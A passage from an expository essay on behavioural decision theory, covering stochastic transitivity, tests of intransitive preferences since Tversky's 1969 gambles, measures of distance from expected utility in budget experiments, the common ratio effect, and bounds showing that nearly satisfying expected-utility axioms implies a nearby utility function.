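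where F never falls as the difference grows and equals 1/2 when it is zero. If P(AB) and P(BC) are at least 1/2, then A has at least as much utility as B, and B at least as much as C. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either, and P(AC) is at least as large as P(AB) and P(BC).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(AC) be at least 1/2. The moderate version requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC). According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), economists use the three conditions to describe how much harder some pairs are to compare than others.

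People can violate strong stochastic transitivity without being confused. Someone might value a weekend trip at $200 on 60% of days and at $50 on the rest. She would always pick $101 over $100, and she would pick the trip over $101 on 60% of days. The condition would then require her to pick the trip over $100 every day, but she would do so on only 60% of days.

### A different utility function each time

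Her choices fit a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Noise around one utility function is a special case, because adding errors to fixed utilities produces a slightly different function each time. Some economists define random utility as this special case. For example, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) writes it as a fixed utility plus a random error. For choices between two options, only the order of the utilities matters, so a set of choice probabilities fits a random utility model without ties exactly when it fits some mixture of rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) attributes this 1960 result to Block and Marschak.

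A mixture of rankings can produce majority choices that cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who always offers his adviser two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality, but she always picks the closer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB, so two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, known as Condorcet's paradox.

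There is a limit to how strongly a mixture of rankings can cycle. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each one agrees with at most two of the three. The three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2:

P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2.

Since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC), this is the same as the triangle inequality,

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. If she had picked A over B, B over C and C over A three quarters of the time each, the left side would be 3/4 + 3/4 − 1/4 = 5/4, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. Her preferences would have to be cyclic at least a quarter of the time, because the three probabilities add up to 9/4, and that cycle contributes 3 to the sum while any other state contributes at most 2.

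The triangle inequality can also rule out choices that look more sensible than the adviser's. Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, with A first, B second and C third. But if he ranks A below B at most 10% of the time and B below C at most 10% of the time, he can rank A below C at most 20% of the time, and he picks C over A 30% of the time.

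| Example | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Strong | Weak | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | 80% | 80% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trip, $101, $100 | 60% | 100% | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | No | Yes | No |
| Cycle at 3/4 | 75% | 75% | 25% | No | No | No |

For up to five options, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. With more options, further conditions are necessary, and eight options require at least 488 million of them. With five options, about 12% of all possible sets of probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% fit a mixture of rankings. A random utility model is therefore quite restrictive, even though it lets a person change her ranking with every choice.

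### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky designed five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and pick the better chance. Their preferences would then form a cycle: a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

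Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected the eight who showed this pattern. Each then made all ten comparisons 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Tversky wanted to know only whether he could produce cycles reliably, and the experiment cannot measure how common they are because he selected the participants this way.

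Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky expected. The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also picked e over a 85% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he chose by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

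Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five participants. But his test used a chi-square distribution that is valid when a hypothesis fixes probabilities at exact values, whereas weak stochastic transitivity only puts limits on them. Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one participant's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found that Tversky's paper had more than 600 citations over twenty years, while Iverson and Falmagne's correction had fewer than 25.

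### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether Tversky's participants could have had a different ranking each time they chose. Six of the eight violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. Even a striking cycle can be weak evidence against changing rankings, as the first participant's choices illustrate. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in the cycle from a to e and back to a, so in a mixture of rankings the probabilities of these five preferences add up to at most 4. His observed proportions add up to 4.1, a small excess that chance could easily produce with 20 choices per pair. His p-value in the full test is 0.34.

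They also ran the experiment again with 18 students whom they had not selected for any pattern. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as coffee and film rentals. Including filler questions, each student made about 800 choices. Only two of the 54 records (one per student per set) violated the triangle inequalities significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. In 34 of the 54, the observed proportions satisfied both the triangle inequalities and weak stochastic transitivity.

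To check the power of the test, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of probabilities at random from those that break the inequalities and simulated an experiment with each. The test rejected 77% of them. Because 95% of all possible sets break the inequalities, many by a wide margin, this result shows that the test usually detects large violations but tells us less about how well it detects small ones.

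The test for a mixture of rankings can't detect someone who flips a coin, because all the choice probabilities are then 1/2, and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is well below the limit of 1. One student fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly on the gambles with equal average payoffs, yet 49 of the student's 200 triads were circular, when coin flips would produce 50 on average. The distractors included some obviously better gambles to discourage careless answers, so this student may have been indifferent or torn instead of inattentive. Either way, a good fit to a mixture of rankings is no evidence that someone has stable preferences.

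Chance is also a less convincing explanation for the two significant violations than their number suggests, since both came from the same student.

### Patterns that proportions hide

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, but objects to testing transitivity with proportions alone. One person might make all three comparisons between A, B and C in each of 100 rounds, following the ranking ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. Another might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds, and reverse all three preferences in the other 34. Both pick A over B 66% of the time, and their other two proportions differ by only one percentage point. The second person's answers form a cycle in every round, but both people's proportions satisfy the triangle inequality.

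The test misses this because it assumes that a person's answers are independent, as if she drew a new ranking before every choice. In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, she keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of trials and makes independent mistakes. Her true preferences may change between blocks, and they may be cyclic. Each comparison appears twice per block, which makes it possible to estimate the error rate. Let p be the share of blocks in which she truly prefers A to B, and e the probability of a mistake, which must be below 1/2. Then

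probability of picking A both times = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

probability of changing her answer = 2e(1 − e).

The same equations apply to a group of people who each complete one block, with p as the share who truly prefer A. For one pair of gambles in the experiment with 327 people, 71 changed their answer, which gives an error rate of about 12%. Of the rest, 181 picked the safer gamble both times and 75 picked the riskier one both times. If the two answers had been independent, those numbers would have been only about 143 and 37. The true-and-error model fits the observed numbers closely. However, people differ in their tastes, so these data do not show that one person's answers depend on one another.

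Repeating the choices also helps distinguish true cycles from mistakes. With an error rate of 12%, someone with the ranking ABC has a 9.3% chance of reporting the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, but less than a 1% chance of reporting it twice in the same block. Someone who truly has those cyclic preferences has a 46% chance of reporting it twice. *Empirical Tests of Intransitivity Predicted by Models of Risky Choice* describes five studies that looked for repeated cycles and found very few people who had them. In the experiment with 327 people, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive for one set of three gambles.

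Birnbaum also found signs of dependence in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds that were further apart in time resembled each other less, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* with a test that counts how often a student changed their choice from one presentation of a pair to the next. If the student picks one of the gambles independently with probability θ each time, 20 presentations should contain 38θ(1 − θ) changes on average. Only 17 of 540 tests (3%) found a significant departure from this number. Cha and colleagues also criticised Birnbaum's (2012) tests of independence, because their false-alarm rates are unknown and no student failed them for all three sets of gambles.

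This reply reduces the worry about drift but doesn't answer the original objection, because the test of switches examines each pair separately. If the person with only cyclic rounds went through them in random order, her answers about any one pair would look independent. Detecting her cycles requires looking at the three comparisons together. Cha and colleagues point out that this is impractical with the existing data, since ten comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns of answers and each student provided only 20. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, responds that researchers need new experiments that repeat every comparison within each block. He also reports earlier experiments in which some people reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another, which is extremely unlikely if every choice is independent.

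The dispute matters for at least one student, who reported the same cycle on four of Tversky's gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. If the answers were independent and came from a mixture of rankings, the probability of that cycle in any round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or 32%. Birnbaum hesitates to call the cycle real because there were five sets of four gambles in which to find one. But the student's violation of the triangle inequalities, not significant in the full data, became significant when Cha and colleagues dropped the first four rounds. Perhaps one or two of the 18 students had real cycles, which would fit Birnbaum's view that Tversky's effect exists but is rare.

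### Cycles that survive the correction

Other gambles produce cycles more often. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B more than C in five, and C more than A in five, so anyone who always picks the lottery likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with the true-and-error model, and Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, reports that the results generally support the original finding, so correcting for error does not remove all cycles.

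Response times offer another way to separate noise from preference. If people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger, then someone who picks A slightly more often than B, but picks B much faster, may prefer B on average. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) combines choice frequencies with response times and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. In two data sets, it found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity were genuine, meaning that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain them. This conflicts with Birnbaum's finding that few people repeat a cycle. Both results may be right, since the methods and the choices differ, but the conclusion from response times depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

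Noise around stable preferences also often fails to explain how people's choices relate to the values they state. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* examines 424 experiments in which the same people chose between options and stated valuations. The share who chose the safe option was largely consistent with stable preferences given the group's average preference, but often inconsistent with them once the analysis also accounted for each person's stated valuation.

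### What "consistent up to noise" allows

If a person's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and fit a model such as Bradley-Terry, a researcher can summarise them with one utility function. This function ranks the options and predicts how often the person will pick one over another, even for pairs they have never compared. Its scale depends on how noisy the choices are, so if the person starts making fewer mistakes, the fitted differences in utility grow, even though their preferences may be no stronger.

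Choices that fit only a mixture of rankings do not justify such a summary. For the first adviser, the best single ranking of the three meeting places predicts 56% of her choices. A researcher who knew where she was teaching could predict all of them with one utility function based on distance. Without that information, even perfect knowledge of her choice probabilities might not reveal which rankings she switches between. If someone is equally likely to choose either option from any pair of A, B and C, she may follow the ranking ABC on half of all days and CBA on the rest, or she may be equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. From a menu of all three, she will never choose B in the first case but will choose it a third of the time in the second.

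## How far risky choices lie from expected utility

A person can rank gambles consistently and still not maximise expected utility. The best-known evidence comes from two choices in a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky:

- $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000

According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 80% of participants took the sure $3,000, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have made both these choices.

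### The common ratio pattern

Some utility function fits both choices. It could assign 4 to the sure $3,000, 3 to the 80% chance of $4,000, 2 to the 20% chance of $4,000, and 1 to the 25% chance of $3,000. But no expected-utility function fits them. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, then

taking the sure $3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), while

taking the 20% chance of $4,000 requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

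The conflicting choices violate independence. Suppose a participant chooses between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, but a draw then ends the game three times out of four before she gets what she chose. She is in effect choosing between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Independence requires her to have the same preference with or without the draw. Economists call the reversal the common ratio pattern because it appears when both chances of winning are multiplied by the same number, here 1/4.

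The pattern does not show how far someone is from expected utility. If $3,000 is worth 81% as much to her as $4,000, she should take the sure $3,000. The scaled-down gambles then have expected utilities of 0.2025 and 0.2 (counting $4,000 as 1), so she would switch to the $4,000 gamble if she overestimated its 20% chance by slightly more than a quarter of a percentage point. But someone who distorts probabilities far more could make the same two choices.

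### The smallest error that restores expected utility

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) uses budget choices to measure directly how far a person's choices depart from expected utility. The measure, e*, is the smallest error in her beliefs, perceived prices or utilities that would make her choices fit expected utility.

The online appendix by Echenique and colleagues gives an example with two accounts, red and blue, that are equally likely to pay out. Points in the red account always cost 1.

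| Budget | Money to spend | Price of blue points | Red points bought | Blue points bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 2/3 | 5 | 40.5 |
| Second | 18 | 1/2 | 8 | 20 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 25.25 on the second budget, more than the person had. Her CCEI is therefore 1. But she bought more red points on the second budget even though she had less money and blue points were cheaper, which a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would not do.

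To see why, write m(x) for the extra utility of one more point when she already has x. Risk aversion means that m never rises as x grows. With equal chances, the first-order condition is that the ratio of her extra utilities equals the ratio of the prices:

first budget: m(5)/m(40.5) = 1/(2/3) = 1.5,

second budget: m(8)/m(20) = 1/(1/2) = 2.

Since m(5) is at least m(8) and m(40.5) is at most m(20), the first ratio should be at least as large as the second, but it is smaller.

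The conflict disappears if she misjudged the chances. Suppose she thought the blue account had a 53.6% chance of paying out on the first budget, and the red account had a 53.6% chance on the second. Both ratios of extra utilities then become about 1.73. Her odds were wrong by a factor of 1.155 each time, and no smaller error would remove the conflict, so e* is 0.155. In general, e* is the smallest e for which the odds on each budget need to be wrong by a factor of at most 1 + e.

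Echenique and colleagues prove that errors in perceived prices, or in the utility of a payment from a particular account, would have to be equally large. When restricted to risk-averse expected utility, De Clippel and Rozen's index of errors in trade-offs equals e*/(1 + e*), so it is the same measure on another scale.

The condition behind e* is roughly that people buy more where points are cheaper. To test it, a researcher pairs larger amounts with smaller ones, using each budget equally often for both. She divides the price of the larger amount by the price of the smaller in each pair, then multiplies the results. If the accounts are not equally likely to pay out, she first divides each price by its account's probability. Under risk-averse expected utility, the product never exceeds 1. With errors of up to e, it can reach (1 + e)^k, where k is the number of larger amounts left after cancelling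 any that also appear as smaller ones. In the example, pairing 8 with 5 and 40.5 with 20 gives 1 × (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3. Here k is 2 and 1.155² is about 4/3, so e must be at least about 0.155.

In practice, a computer searches for a value of m for each amount the person chose, rather than checking every possible set of pairs. The values must never rise as the amounts grow, and the computer picks those that make the largest mismatch with the price ratios as small as possible. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences and makes all the constraints linear.

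### Scores in three large panels

Echenique and colleagues calculated e* for the Dutch adults in Choi and colleagues' study and for two American panels. Each person made 25 budget choices. Only five of the 3,724 people made choices that fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly.

| Panel | Group | People | e*, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Everyone | 1,182 | 1.56 | 2.73 | 4.18 |
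| Dutch | CCEI of 1 | 270 | 1.15 | 2.66 | 4.87 |
| American, 2016 | Everyone | 1,119 | 1.66 | 2.53 | 3.59 |
| American, 2016 | CCEI of 1 | 210 | 0.79 | 3.09 | 3.59 |
| American, 2019 | Everyone | 1,423 | 1.16 | 2.08 | 3.37 |
| American, 2019 | CCEI of 1 | 315 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 3.04 |

The median Dutch score is equivalent to treating a 50% chance as 79% on at least one budget. People with a perfect CCEI have almost as wide a range of scores as everyone else, and in the 2016 American panel their median score is worse than everyone else's. A high CCEI is therefore little evidence that someone maximises expected utility.

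These scores exaggerate the typical mistake, because e* depends on a person's worst choices. Many participants put more points into the more expensive account, although swapping the amounts would have kept the chances the same and saved money. On average, people did this on 24% to 34% of their budgets, depending on the panel. If one account costs twice as much as the other, a single choice of this kind makes e* at least 1, however small the difference between the two amounts. In the 2016 American panel, 172 people have the same e* of 3.59 because of one budget on which one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other.

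A slip of the mouse can have the same effect. Suppose someone wants to avoid all risk and has 18 to spend at prices of 1 and 1/2. She should buy 12 points in each account. If she clicks slightly off target and buys 12.1 of the expensive points and 11.8 of the cheap ones, her e* is 1. Between 6% and 12% of each panel split their points almost equally on every budget, and Echenique and colleagues found the highest e* in each panel among these people.

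Choosing more of the expensive points is also weak evidence against independence in particular, since many rival theories of risky choice rule it out too. Simulated people who chose at random scored worse than the real participants, but those who chose at random without ever buying more of the expensive points scored much better. Much of the measured distance from expected utility therefore probably comes from the mistake of buying more of the expensive points.

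In all three panels, people aged 16 to 34 were closer to expected utility on average than those aged 65 and over. Higher cognitive ability was also linked to being closer. This held for Dutch participants who got at least two questions right on the three-question intuition test, and for Americans who were quicker to answer questions such as how many digits are in 888, where the tempting answer is 8. The links with age and cognitive ability were similar when Echenique and colleagues removed the one or two choices that took each person furthest from expected utility.

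Echenique and colleagues also tested whether people might be maximising expected utility but misperceiving prices. Even under the assumptions that produced the most rejections, they could reject this explanation for only 30% of the Dutch panel and for 11% and 21% of the two American panels. The rejection rates depend heavily on how much misperception the test allows, so they do not show that expected utility describes the other participants well.

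### Testing expected utility without risk aversion

A person who maximises expected utility and always likes risk would put everything into one account. About 76% of participants never did so, and only 2% did so on more than half of their budgets. Echenique and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to assume risk aversion. But someone can like some risks and avoid others, and Polisson, Quah and Renou's 2020 method allows for this.

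Their method checks a finite grid of amounts, consisting of zero and every amount the person chose. In the example with red and blue points, the grid is 0, 5, 8, 20 and 40.5. On the second budget, every other affordable pair of amounts from the grid gives her fewer points in one account and no more in the other. On the first budget, the only real competitors to 5 and 40.5 are 8 and 20, in either order. Her choices therefore pass if

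u(5) + u(40.5) > u(8) + u(20),

which is true even if u(x) = x. Polisson, Quah and Renou prove that if a function on the grid passes, some increasing utility function on all amounts also fits the choices.

Suppose 20 points would pay for something she badly wants, and 40.5 points for something she wants even more. On the first budget, she can buy 40.5 blue points and still have enough money for 5 red ones. On the second, she can buy 20 blue points and still have enough for 8 red ones. She bought these two bundles, so her choices fit expected utility exactly, although e* is 0.155.

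When choices fail the test, Polisson, Quah and Renou shrink every budget by the same fraction until the choices pass, as in the CCEI for GARP. In the 2016 American panel, the median CCEI is 0.889 and the median score for expected utility is 0.730. A typical participant's budgets therefore have to shrink by about 11% before the choices fit some utility function, and by about 27% before they fit expected utility.

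This score and e* can disagree even when both assume risk aversion, because they measure different errors. If the two accounts cost 1 and 2/3, buying 22 of the expensive points and 15 of the cheap ones gives an e* of 0.5, and so does buying 28 and 6. The Polisson-Quah-Renou score is 0.927 for the first bundle and 0.771 for the second, because swapping the amounts would have saved 7% of the budget in the first case and 23% in the second. For the person who clicked slightly off an equal split, the score is 0.99. The Polisson-Quah-Renou score is therefore better for judging how much money the mistakes wasted, while e* is better for detecting that someone responds to prices in the wrong way.

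### How often the common ratio pattern appears

Common ratio experiments test independence more directly than budget choices do. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 versions of the experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. They compared how many people showed the common ratio pattern with how many showed its reverse, choosing the risky option when the alternative is certain but the safer one in the scaled-down choice. The common ratio pattern was significantly more frequent in 85 versions (59%), the reverse in 15 (10%), and neither in 43 (30%).

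The result depends on the details of the experiment. In a 2019 study by Leland and colleagues, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 137 people chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, then between scaled-down versions of the same gambles. The table shows how many people made each kind of reversal.

| Chances multiplied by | Simple format: common ratio | Simple format: reverse | Frequency format: common ratio | Frequency format: reverse |
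|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 2 | 41 | 7 |

The pattern became much more common as the chances shrank, and much rarer when the experimenters presented the same chances as frequencies. The pattern also depends on the prizes. In a 2010 experiment by Blavatskyy with a top prize of $40, the common ratio pattern outnumbered its reverse 14 to 6 when the other prize was $35, but the reverse outnumbered it 36 to 12 when the other prize was $20.

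### Noise or preference

Random error could produce many of these results. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes normally distributed errors when comparing two gambles. If the sure amount's expected utility is higher by one standard deviation of those errors, she will take it 84% of the time. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so she takes the safer of the scaled-down gambles only 60% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will show the common ratio pattern 34% of the time and its reverse only 10% of the time. Someone who prefers the riskier option will more often show the reverse pattern, which may explain the results with the $20 prize.

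The effect of noise depends on where it enters the model. In a random utility model that contains only expected-utility functions, reducing the chances of winning by the same factor in both options cannot change how often a person chooses the safer one. Under that model, any such change would be evidence against expected utility.

In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a test that works for both kinds of noise. Under this test, a common ratio effect is present only if most choices favour the sure amount in the original problem and most favour the riskier gamble in the scaled-down one. Noise around one expected-utility function can bring the share choosing the preferred option close to 50%, but it cannot reverse the majority. By this test, 41% of the 143 versions show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

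In a group, however, a reversed majority can still be consistent with expected utility. Suppose 70% of participants prefer the safer option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. They always take the sure $3,000, but choose at random between the scaled-down gambles because the difference is too small to notice. The other 30% prefer the riskier option in both problems. They always take it in the scaled-down problem, but mistakenly take the sure $3,000 a third of the time. Then 80% of the group take the sure $3,000 and 65% take the 20% chance of $4,000, as in the experiment.

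This explanation has limits. Leland and colleagues found that, in the simple format, 93% of people took the sure $30, but only 31% took the safer option when the chances in both options were multiplied by 0.05. If people choose what they prefer at least half the time, at most 62% can have preferred the safer option. The other 38% would take the sure $30 at most half the time, so at most 81% of the group should have taken it.

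Most of the 143 versions stay within this limit, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that checking against the limit is a very weak test. They simulated people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. Only 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments exceeded the limit, while the majority test detected the effect in 9,727.

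In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked participants to state amounts of money. Participants stated what sure sum was as good as a gamble such as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum, at a 25% chance, was as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility the two sums should be equal, and under a common ratio preference the second should be higher. The study found no systematic difference among 900 participants. The same people also made ordinary choices between gambles, which showed how noise can create the common ratio effect in people who do not have the preference.

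Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that average valuations can also mislead. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money, so an 80% chance of $100 has a utility of 8 and is worth $64 to her. If her errors are equally likely to be 1 unit of utility too high or too low, she will state $49 or $81, an average of $65. She is then asked what sum, won with a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $100. The correct answer is again $64, but the same errors now shift the utility of the sum by 4 units, so she will state $16 or $144, an average of $80. She appears to have a common ratio preference although she has none. Because this bias would create an effect, it does not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. McGranaghan and colleagues also compared how often each sum was the higher one, which avoids this problem but requires the errors to be symmetric.

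Differences in the gambles used may explain more of the disagreement. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. This hypothetical person showed the common ratio pattern in only 10.5% of them, all with a sure amount within about 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier experiments mostly used gambles like these, while McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to the choices in that study, they found the common ratio pattern in 10% of cases and the reverse pattern in another 10%.

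*Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues) tested individuals instead of groups. In Zurich, 115 students made each choice 11 times. The researchers inferred that a student preferred the safer option only if, at every moment after the question appeared, she had already chosen it in more of the 11 trials than the riskier one. Like the response-time study of cycles, this method assumes that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It identified a preference in almost 90% of cases.

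For one set of gambles, 9% of the students preferred the risk when the alternative was certain, and 61% preferred it after the chances shrank. At least 52% must therefore have switched from the certain option to the risk, which is called a common ratio preference. The minimum was 54% for another set and 37% for a third. These figures leave out students whose preferences the method could not identify. Differences between students' expected-utility functions cannot explain these results, because individual students reversed their own preferences.

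These findings are strong evidence that many people violate independence for some gambles, but they do not show how common violations are across all gambles. They can also be compatible with the valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, because people may evaluate gambles differently when they choose and when they name a price. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) found that people's answers about common ratio gambles differed systematically depending on whether they chose between the gambles, priced them, or rated how happy they would be with them. An expected-utility function that fits someone's stated prices may therefore predict her choices badly.

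## When nearly satisfying an axiom guarantees a nearby utility function

These experiments measure how far people's choices are from expected utility, but they do not show that someone who violates independence only slightly must have preferences close to an expected-utility maximiser's. Small violations might add up as gambles become more complicated, until no expected-utility function is close to her preferences. Chambers and Echenique prove that this cannot happen when there are few prizes, and they calculate an upper limit on the distance. The phrase "almost implies near" in their title comes from Anderson (1986), *“Almost” implies “near”*, which proves for a wide class of mathematical properties that anything that almost has the property is near something that has it exactly. Anderson's result does not determine how near, so each case needs its own calculation.

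### A common scale

The gap between two utility functions is meaningful only on a fixed scale, so Chambers and Echenique set both functions to 0 at the worst prize and 1 at the best. But fixing these endpoints is not enough. Suppose one function assigns a gamble between the best and worst prizes a utility equal to the chance of the best prize, and another assigns it the square of that chance. Both functions run from 0 to 1 and rank these gambles in the same order, but they assign an even chance utilities of 0.5 and 0.25.

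Chambers and Echenique avoid this problem by defining u through indifference. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The utility of a gamble is the probability p at which she is indifferent between that gamble and a chance p of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75. Every gamble has exactly one such p if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, she finds no gamble better than a certain trip to Cardiff or worse than a certain trip to Amsterdam, and she always prefers a higher chance of Cardiff.

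The expected-utility function, which they call ℓ, gives each certain prize the same value as u does and averages those values for gambles. Take a gamble with a 50% chance of Bangkok and a 25% chance of each of the other cities. Its expected utility is

ℓ = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625.

If she finds this gamble as good as a 60% chance of going to Cardiff, then u is 0.6 and the gap is 0.025. ℓ therefore overvalues the gamble by an amount equivalent to raising her chance of going to Cardiff by 2.5 percentage points.

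### The bounds for gambles

Suppose someone finds one gamble as good as a chance α₀ of the best prize, and another as good as a chance α₁. If she gets the first gamble with probability λ and the second otherwise, then under expected utility she must find this mixture as good as a chance λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁. Chambers and Echenique's relaxed axiom, ε-reduction of compound lotteries, allows her answer to differ from this by less than ε. For example, under expected utility the traveller should find a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam as good as a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. If ε is 0.02, any answer between 35.5% and 39.5% satisfies the relaxed axiom.

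Their first theorem is that, under this axiom and the conditions above, every gamble over n prizes satisfies

|u − ℓ| < (n − 1)ε.

This holds because a gamble can be built one prize at a time. Mixing the first two prizes creates an error of less than ε. Mixing in each further prize multiplies the existing error by the weight of the earlier mixture, which is at most 1, and adds a new error of less than ε. A gamble over n prizes takes n − 1 steps, so the total error stays below (n − 1)ε. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the total error is below 0.04.

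Conversely, if u and ℓ always differ by less than ε, the preferences satisfy the relaxed axiom with 4ε. One large violation therefore rules out a close approximation. If the traveller's answer for some mixture is wrong by 10 percentage points, u and ℓ must differ by at least 0.025 somewhere.

An experimenter can find the equivalent chances with price lists, but can test only some of the possible mixtures. The data can therefore show that a proposed ε is too small, but not that it is large enough. If random error makes the traveller's answers vary by five points from day to day, they will appear to violate the axiom even if her underlying preferences satisfy it exactly.

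The second theorem relaxes independence. When two equally good gambles are each mixed with the same third gamble, independence requires the mixtures to be equally good if the proportions are the same. The theorem only requires them to be equally good in proportions that differ by less than ε. With d + 1 prizes, Chambers and Echenique show that the gap between u and ℓ is then below (d + 1)²ε, which is 0.18 for three prizes and ε = 0.02. This bound is larger because their proof replaces each prize with an equivalent chance of the best prize, and every replacement can shift the weights of all the others. After d + 1 replacements, each of the d + 1 weights may be wrong by almost (d + 1)ε.

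With many prizes, both bounds are much looser than they need to be. Two functions that run from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. With ε = 0.02, the first bound reaches 1 at 51 prizes and the second passes it at eight. If we mix four prizes in two pairs and then mix the pairs, instead of adding prizes one at a time, each prize goes through two steps rather than up to three, and the error stays below 2ε. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2002), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, worked out how tight this kind of bound can be for almost convex functions. Their result applies to both u − ℓ and ℓ − u, and it limits the gap to 5/3 × ε for three prizes and 3.4ε for ten. The limit grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of prizes.

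A similar argument improves the second bound. In a mixture of two gambles, we can replace each gamble in turn with an equivalent chance of the best prize. Each replacement changes the proportions by less than ε, so relaxed independence with ε implies relaxed reduction with 2ε. The table shows all four bounds for ε = 0.02.

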